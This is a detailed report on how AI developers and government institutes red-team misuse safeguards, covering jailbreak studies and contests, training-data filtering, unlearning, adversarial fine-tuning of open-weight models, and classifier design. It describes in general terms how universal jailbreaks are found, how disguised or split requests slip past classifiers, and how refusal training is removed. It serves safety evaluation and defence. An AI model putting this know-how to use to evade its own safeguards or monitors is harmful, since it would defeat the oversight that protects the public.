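In-house testers see the most of how a model and its safeguards work. OpenAI's own staff could read Astra's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering) and the internal rules of its safeguards. This access helps them understand why an attack failed and adapt it. But they also have the worst incentives, because they work for the company that wants to launch the model. Clymer and colleagues try to eliminate this conflict of interest by design.

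Public contests, such as those Anthropic ran against its classifiers, draw many participants who know little about the system. Domain experts matter most in grading, since a jailbreak specialist may not notice that a confidently worded laboratory protocol is wrong.

Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, measured how much human skill adds to automation. They collected 67 building blocks, largely from publicly known jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the expert-guided ones (46%). On xAI's Grok 4.5, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. The experts did best in the same domains where random search did best. Automated search therefore seems useful for finding where a model is weak, but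 not for measuring how weak it is. Even the expert figures don't cover every kind of attack, because the study excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses.

### The institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public record of outside testing comes from work by two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The two companies whose models they tested took part voluntarily and published accounts of the work on the same day in September 2025.

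OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025, before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the systems that monitor conversations. The two teams met roughly weekly. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to AISI's attacks, and AISI then attacked them again.

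AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its products, fix how it enforced its rules, or retrain its classifiers. AISI also found errors in how OpenAI had configured the finished product. These errors let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and AISI could not have found them by testing the model or the classifiers alone.

By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but they took sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would therefore probably lose their account before finishing. That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. Clymer and colleagues' separate test of bans would fill this gap.

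CAISI's work with OpenAI that July addressed a different danger, in which an outsider takes over a ChatGPT Agent session and impersonates its user. CAISI found two new flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer. They also saw the scores that the classifiers gave their attempts, along with documents on known vulnerabilities. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards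 rather than patch the single flaw. This restructuring is strong evidence that the testing had practical value, since a company is unlikely to redesign a system just for appearances.

The institutes published very little. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the deep access the companies gave it and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST does the same on CAISI's behalf, so the public learned about the weaknesses from the companies. Neither company disclosed how long the successful attacks took to develop or how many weaknesses remained.

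Totals from the institutes are also hard to interpret. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports "dozens of vulnerabilities" from AISI's biosecurity work with the two companies, and 62,000 from an exercise on AI agents with the testing firm Gray Swan. These counts are so far apart that they almost certainly use different units.

### What a system card tells the reader

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, when it released its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber. The capability results are detailed. For one biology test, OpenAI explains who wrote the 156 questions and reports that 12 independent experts also took the test. It gives the threshold (36.4%) and Astra's score (48.4%), so a reader who disagrees with the threshold can still use the result.

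The results on safeguards are harder to use. OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks and gave them partial inside access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI does not name the organisations or state how many people took part, how many hours they worked or how many attacks they tried. It describes the criteria in general terms, without numerical cut-offs, so readers cannot tell how close the near misses came to meeting them.

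OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. The company says it implemented mitigations and continues to test them. Its staff had better access than the four organisations, which may explain the difference, but more time or a looser definition of success might also explain it. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. This figure indicates the scale of the testing but is little help in judging robustness, because OpenAI doesn't report how many hours each discovery took.

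In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused, although such answers can differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

Other figures are misleading without the test conditions. On one set of biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. OpenAI explains that it had built the attacks to beat earlier models and ran them without the classifiers that protect the product. Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on and found no universal jailbreak.

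OpenAI calls the safeguards section a public summary of an internal report that contains details useful to attackers. That is a good reason to withhold successful prompts, but not the number of hours testers worked.

### What a clean result means

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and for higher p it is even lower, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts.

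The calculation suits automated attacks drawn at random from a fixed pool. None of Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 was a universal jailbreak, which puts the rate for that pool below about 0.3%. This limit applies only to random draws. On Gemini, expert guidance raised the rate about 25-fold with the same building blocks. Timm and colleagues convert such results into a minimum that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend, but warn that finding no universal jailbreaks does not guarantee security.

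Human attempts violate the assumption of independence in two ways. First, one person's attempts resemble each other. If ten testers each make 30 attempts that vary a single idea, the evidence may be worth closer to ten attempts than 300, which would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Second, people learn from failure, as CAISI's team did with ChatGPT Agent. The 301st attempt draws on what the first 300 revealed, so it may be more likely to succeed than any earlier attempt.

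For this reason, the effort testers spent before their first success is more informative than the share of attempts that failed. Clymer and colleagues' curves measure this effort directly. In one of its automated tests, OpenAI similarly allows the attacker several tries and counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of them. When no tester succeeds, the most useful result to report is how long they searched, along with their skill and access. That result is weak evidence about people with more skill or patience. AISI's testers, who have both, found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report.

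### The "security theatre" criticism

In January 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* surveyed the industry's exercises and the research behind them. It said that red-teaming can be valuable, but argued that appeals to it as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. The term was so vague that a company could choose the scope, the testers and the definition of success, and then announce that it had red-teamed its model.

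Later critics added that the work is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming began in military war games as a way to question whether a plan suited the problem, and criticizes AI testers for looking mainly for technical flaws in models. A red team might correctly find that one company's safeguards hold without considering whether the attacker would just use another company's model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's in-house work, concedes part of this, acknowledging open questions about method and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective.

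Defenders reply that shared methods and outside testers can address the problem. AISI offers developers a template with its principles. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends common benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily testers bypass the safeguards. It also calls for separate results for each way a company offers a model, because safeguards may differ between platforms. Timm and colleagues have shown that an outside group can run one test on several companies' models and publish the criteria. To address secrecy, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* proposes publishing some test material and withholding the rest, so that experts can judge a test without enabling developers to game it.

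The record supports the defenders' view that red-teaming helps companies find and fix weaknesses. AISI and CAISI found serious ones, and the companies fixed many of them. The critics have the better case on red-teaming as public evidence. A reader of the Astra card, for example, can't tell whether the four firms searched for months or for a weekend. Shared methods won't change that while companies can ignore them, and outside testers will change it only if they can publish their own findings. The missing facts are mostly basic: how many testers took part, how long they worked, what access they had, what counted as success, and how many of the jailbreaks they found still work.

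## Protections inside the model, and models released for download

Red-teamers usually attack a finished product in which several safeguards work at once. Some of these safeguards are built into the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Developers can train the model to decline harmful requests, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or try to remove dangerous knowledge it has already learned.

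### Refusals and safe answers

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. This later stage includes refusal training, in which the developer collects harmful and harmless requests and rewards the model for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest.

A softer version rewards the model for safe general answers. Someone who asks about a toxin then learns how it affects the body and how doctors treat it, but not how to make it. This suits dual-use subjects because the model can give the same answer to a student and a poisoner. Deciding where general knowledge stops is hard, since several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one.

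Either way, the training changes the model's behavior much more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model. A jailbreak bypasses the training, and anyone who can train the model further can undo it.

### Filtering the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns the material and users can't extract it later. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this by training several models from scratch, with and without a filter.

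The filter's first stage is a blocklist of keywords, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to bioweapons. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these keywords to need further review. A small classifier can then check the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the main training set.

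The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team measured their hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous information. The set needed cleaning first, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of knowledge in other subjects.

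More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted tampering, which means altering a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them what they had missed, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, and the models resisted throughout. Earlier protections, added after pretraining, typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

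Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web. The team points out that a person with a search engine could find the same document without the model, so the model may add little. That is convincing for a simple fact, but much less so for a technical paper that a novice can find but not understand, because the model then provides uplift by explaining it.

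It is also unclear how much protection 10,000 steps of resistance provides. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable text. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But researchers don't yet know how much of it an attacker would need.

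Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers can make filtering considerably stronger. Both used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability just as much but harmed other abilities less. Filtering also worked better as models grew. The largest filtered models were roughly as capable in medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

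*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Between ordinary training steps, it inserted steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Raising a one-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that suitable text is the attacker's scarcest resource. If they are right, increasing the amount of text an attacker needs is valuable, because computing power is much easier to buy.

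The big uncertainty is whether the encouraging trend with size would continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, while Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion, more than 400 times as many.

Evidence from a commercial model is less encouraging. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. The two performed about equally well on general tests and on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as much text about a subject can still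 learn it. But it does make a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data almost worthless without details. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

Filtering training data is also the usual safeguard for models that work with DNA and proteins. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that further training on the missing genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much protection the filter initially provided.

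O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to do little against broad tendencies such as toxic language, and models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. Filtering would probably also work poorly against cyber offence, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming knowledge that developers want models to keep. The language-model experiments described here tested only biology and medicine.

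*Position* (2026) makes a different, political objection, arguing that the same technique lets a developer suppress historical events or unwelcome viewpoints, and that manipulated public data can create the same gaps in other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a good reason for developers to publish the categories of material they remove, and doing so would reveal very little to an attacker.

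### Unlearning

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished one. They typically use one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain, and adjust the weights until the model does badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. Circuit breaking, the strongest such method in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

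Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests. But further training, even on unrelated text, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective and left the filtered models unchanged. This is probably because unlearning, much like refusal training, hides knowledge without erasing it. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

Unlearning is more useful as a second layer. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries that defeated filtering, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. An attack that combined further training with supplied documents defeated each method alone and both together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching models false biology, but found no convincing benefit. In many cases the false documents raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

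When removal succeeds, vaccine researchers lose the knowledge too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping it in the model behind a digital marker that only the developer's servers can add to a conversation. The model refuses to use the knowledge unless the marker is present. The paper acknowledges that the retained knowledge becomes a risk if someone gets around the marker. The design therefore makes sense only while the developer controls the servers.

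### Why downloadable models are a special case

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer has no control over the computers it runs on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that the developer therefore cannot monitor how people use the model, require them to run classifiers, ban abusers, fix a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but users can often reverse it easily.

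The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. It also notes that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But one person can remove them and share the modified model with everyone else. Wallace and colleagues report that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests, so attackers hardly need to alter them. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu. AISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused cyber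 tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

Releasing weights also has benefits. A hospital or a government can run an open model without sending data to anyone, and can rely on it not to change without warning. Researchers can study its internal workings, and much of the safety research described above depended on this access.

### Testing a model before release

A developer can't recall an open model, so it has to consider before release what other people might turn it into. Until 2025, developers mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that refusal rates are the wrong thing to measure, because determined attackers will modify the model. So before releasing gpt-oss, they modified a copy to make it as dangerous as they could.

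The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing power, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the novice assumed in most safety tests. The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero without harming its abilities. The team then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at cyber.

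Testing only the released model can miss dangerous abilities that appear after extra training. In one biology test, the released model scored zero on open-ended questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

The altered model did less well on other biology tests, and it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model in the comparison, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five percentage points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

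The extra training barely helped with cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level security puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live network.

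According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered two questions in deciding whether to release the models. One was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" capability level, and the other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model stayed below "High". On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

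OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One of these was to further check the test of finding errors in protocols, whose result seemed especially important to whether a model would count as "High".

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it cannot establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and they did not put back the documents that the filter had removed. Their estimate also applies only to a time when the best models failed every simulated network. AISI's 2026 results show that this changed quickly.

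The comparison with other open models has a more basic problem, which Wallace and colleagues raise themselves. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the best one already available. No single release looks significant, but ten of them add up to 20 points, so they recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. The gpt-oss decision did include an absolute limit, the "High" threshold. A developer that relied only on the comparison could justify almost any release, as long as its competitors kept releasing more capable models too.

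*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported this kind of hostile retraining before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says such tests should be a necessary step before every release of a leading open model, and that auditors need full access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

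*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a later, similar test of Apertus, a family of open models built by Swiss public research institutions. The team tested release candidates and versions with their refusals removed, and neither gave useful dual-use information in the cases tried. Removing refusals reveals what a model already knows, whereas OpenAI also tried to teach its model new skills. The Apertus test is therefore less demanding than OpenAI's, but a university or small company could afford to run it.

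A developer can also release a weaker model and keep its strongest one closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta did this in October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. This limits what attackers can download, but only until another developer releases a model as good as Muse Wonder for download.

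### How far behind open models are

AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The newer estimate comes from GLM-5.2, which did about as well as closed models four months older on individual cyber tasks, but only as well as a model nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks.

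*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimated on 16 October 2026 that the gap in cyber was six to seven months. The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July. But it is consistent with AISI's warning that its own result might not hold after the large jump in closed models' cyber skills in April 2026.

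If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open model with the cyber skills that GPT-6 Astra had in September 2026 will appear around March or April 2027. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network. If someone misused an open model that could do the same, its developer could not stop them by closing their account.

Open models are already useful to attackers. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. When a fix is public but has not yet reached users, as was the case here, attackers can use it to find the flaw.

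### Whether attackers just switch models

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, stricter safeguards on closed models may only push them to other tools. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that automated hacking tools were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer unauthorised access to commercial models.

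This shows that attackers use open models, but not that closed models' safeguards are the reason. Price could explain it equally well. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers still find closed models worth paying for. The NCSC did not say how the attacks divided between open models and resold access, which matters because a closed model's safeguards can still obstruct a reseller's customers.

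Safeguards on closed models may only delay misuse. They hinder honest users every day, and they cannot stop an attacker who is willing to wait half a year. But AISI measured a gap of several months between open and closed models, and the best closed models were improving quickly. Uren (2026) therefore overstated the case in June by arguing on the website Lawfare that advances in open models had made the debate over Anthropic's Mythos "moot".

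The gap between closed and open models may also give defenders time they need. AISI describes it as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools. Each new closed model starts another such period, so the benefit recurs as long as open models lag behind.

Events in 2026 give this reading some support. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. It also reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. When attacks did rise, the NCSC found that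 attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the rise. Many organisations had time to prepare but did not use it, so a longer delay would help them only if they installed the fixes.

A six-month delay helps defenders much less in biology than in cyber, because a software company can repair a flaw in days, while vaccines, disease surveillance and laws on DNA orders take years. The cyber estimates also don't measure how far open models lag in biology. Data filtering could lengthen the delay in biology, though probably not in cyber, because its effects can survive both the download and a fair amount of retraining. But developers would have to filter the data for every capable open model, since an attacker needs only one unfiltered model.

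## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can place a second system, usually a classifier, between the model and its users. The classifier scores text for a particular kind of harm and blocks whatever scores too high. If a jailbreak defeats the main model's refusal training, the classifier may still stop the answer from reaching the user.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed to stop universal jailbreaks. They focused on these because novices need specific help with most of the steps in a long process and can't check whether a model's advice is correct. A jailbreak that works on only one question in ten leaves them stuck. A defence can therefore leak some harmful answers and still succeed by this standard.

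### From written rules to a working filter

The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. The chemical-weapons version allows content such as school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and blocks content such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Without the rules on allowed content, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions about chemistry.

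A language model without refusal training then writes questions that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes examples in which the first one refused by accident. The developer creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new ones. Contractors supply ordinary harmless queries. Because the rules are plain text, the developer can respond to a new danger by editing them and generating new examples.

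Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train two classifiers, one that scores the user's prompt and one that scores the answer as the model produces it. At each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If either classifier's score passes a set threshold, the system blocks the exchange. Because the second classifier doesn't need to wait for the complete answer, users can see text as the model writes it.

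The answer classifier is harder to train than the prompt classifier because the labels describe whole answers and the classifier has to act on partial ones. Let z_t be its raw score at token t, and let σ be the function that turns a raw score into a probability. One possible estimate at token t is simply σ(z_t). Another is the highest probability so far, max σ(z_s) over all tokens s up to t. The running maximum matches how the filter works in practice, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. But it makes training unstable, because each round of training then corrects only the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues blended the two:

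(1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max σ(z_s)

They started ω at 0 for stability and raised it gradually to 1, so that by the end the classifier was learning the task it would perform.

The developer still has to choose the thresholds. Lower thresholds catch more attacks but also block more honest users. The choice of threshold accounts for much of the difference between the two systems Anthropic tested in its first round of work.

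### The prototype and its successor in 2025

The prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against CBRN requests. Anthropic and the bug-bounty company HackerOne invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it, and 183 actively participated. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. An answer counted if its score on a checklist of key facts was at least half the average score of an unprotected model's answers.

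Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual description of "over 3,000 hours" is based on the low end of that range. Participants submitted 113 reports, and nine of these contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When an answer had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

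Sharma and colleagues use that best result to illustrate how the classifiers might hinder a long project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. The questions in the test were not equally difficult, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest and four on the hardest.

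A fault in the surrounding software caused what first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. The configuration errors that UK AISI later found in OpenAI's product were the same kind of weakness.

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic therefore could not have offered customers this version, the one in which testers found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours.

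Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the participants' queries. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it further to 0.5%. The prompt classifier therefore missed about a seventh of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the answer classifier missed a quarter of those that got past the prompt classifier. Calculating the combined effect of layered defences requires these conditional rates.

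Anthropic then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, many more examples of harmless content and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% against Claude with only its refusal training and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

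Refusal training alone let through 14% of attacks in the prototype's test and 86% in the synthetic one, probably mainly because the prompts were chosen differently. The synthetic set excluded any prompt that had failed against an unprotected model, whereas many of the human participants in the prototype's test had altered their questions so much that even an unprotected model revealed little. Jailbreak success rates can therefore be compared only when they come from the same set of attacks.

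In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Even so, the challenge took roughly as much effort as the prototype's test and produced a universal jailbreak, which the earlier test had not. The most likely explanation is that the prototype was stronger because it blocked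 nearly half of all traffic, although the participants and questions were also different.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Classifiers can miss requests that an attacker has disguised or divided. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found both weaknesses in further tests of the 2025 design. They attributed them partly to its use of two separate classifiers, one that scored the prompt and another that scored the answer without seeing the prompt.

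Getting around the classifiers in these ways makes the model perform worse. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would get little reliable help at that level of accuracy. But Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less than either of these.

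Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which first scores the prompt, then scores the answer in small batches alongside the prompt. It includes the prompt because an answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful next to the question. The team ran an existing prompt classifier on the whole exchange, which required no special training.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to process the answers as well as the prompts. Most of the later engineering went into reducing this.

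### What two stages cost

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a two-stage system, a cheap screen scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The average cost per exchange is

c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the screen, c2 is the cost of the stronger classifier, and p is the share of exchanges that the screen passes on.

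Suppose the screen costs $1 per thousand exchanges and the stronger classifier costs $3. For a million exchanges, the stronger classifier alone would cost $3,000. If the screen sends 10% of them to the stronger classifier, the two-stage system costs $1,000 + 0.1 × $3,000 = $1,300, a saving of 57%. These proportions are close to those of the system Cunningham and colleagues built, whose screen was about a third the size of the stronger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The screen accounts for 77% of the total cost in this example, the same share they report.

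The team's total saving over the single exchange classifier was larger, at a factor of 5.4. But a newer, better optimised classifier accounts for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the two-stage design.

Once p is small, almost all the remaining cost comes from the screen. In the example, passing on 5% of exchanges instead of 10% would save only $150 more, while a much cheaper screen would save up to $1,000.

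Using two stages can let through more attacks than using the stronger classifier alone, but it also reduces refusals of harmless exchanges. An attack can succeed by getting past the screen alone, because the stronger classifier never receives what the screen lets through. If the screen misses 2% of attacks and the stronger classifier misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. The stronger classifier working alone would miss 5%, assuming its miss rate stayed the same. The system refuses a harmless exchange only when both stages flag it. If the screen flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the stronger classifier flags 0.5% of those, the system refuses 0.05%.

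A developer should therefore make the screen oversensitive and rely on the stronger classifier to filter out false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the screen flagged the vast majority of examples from their own red-teaming.

### Probes that measure internal activity

The cheapest screen reuses work that the main model has already done. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

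p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

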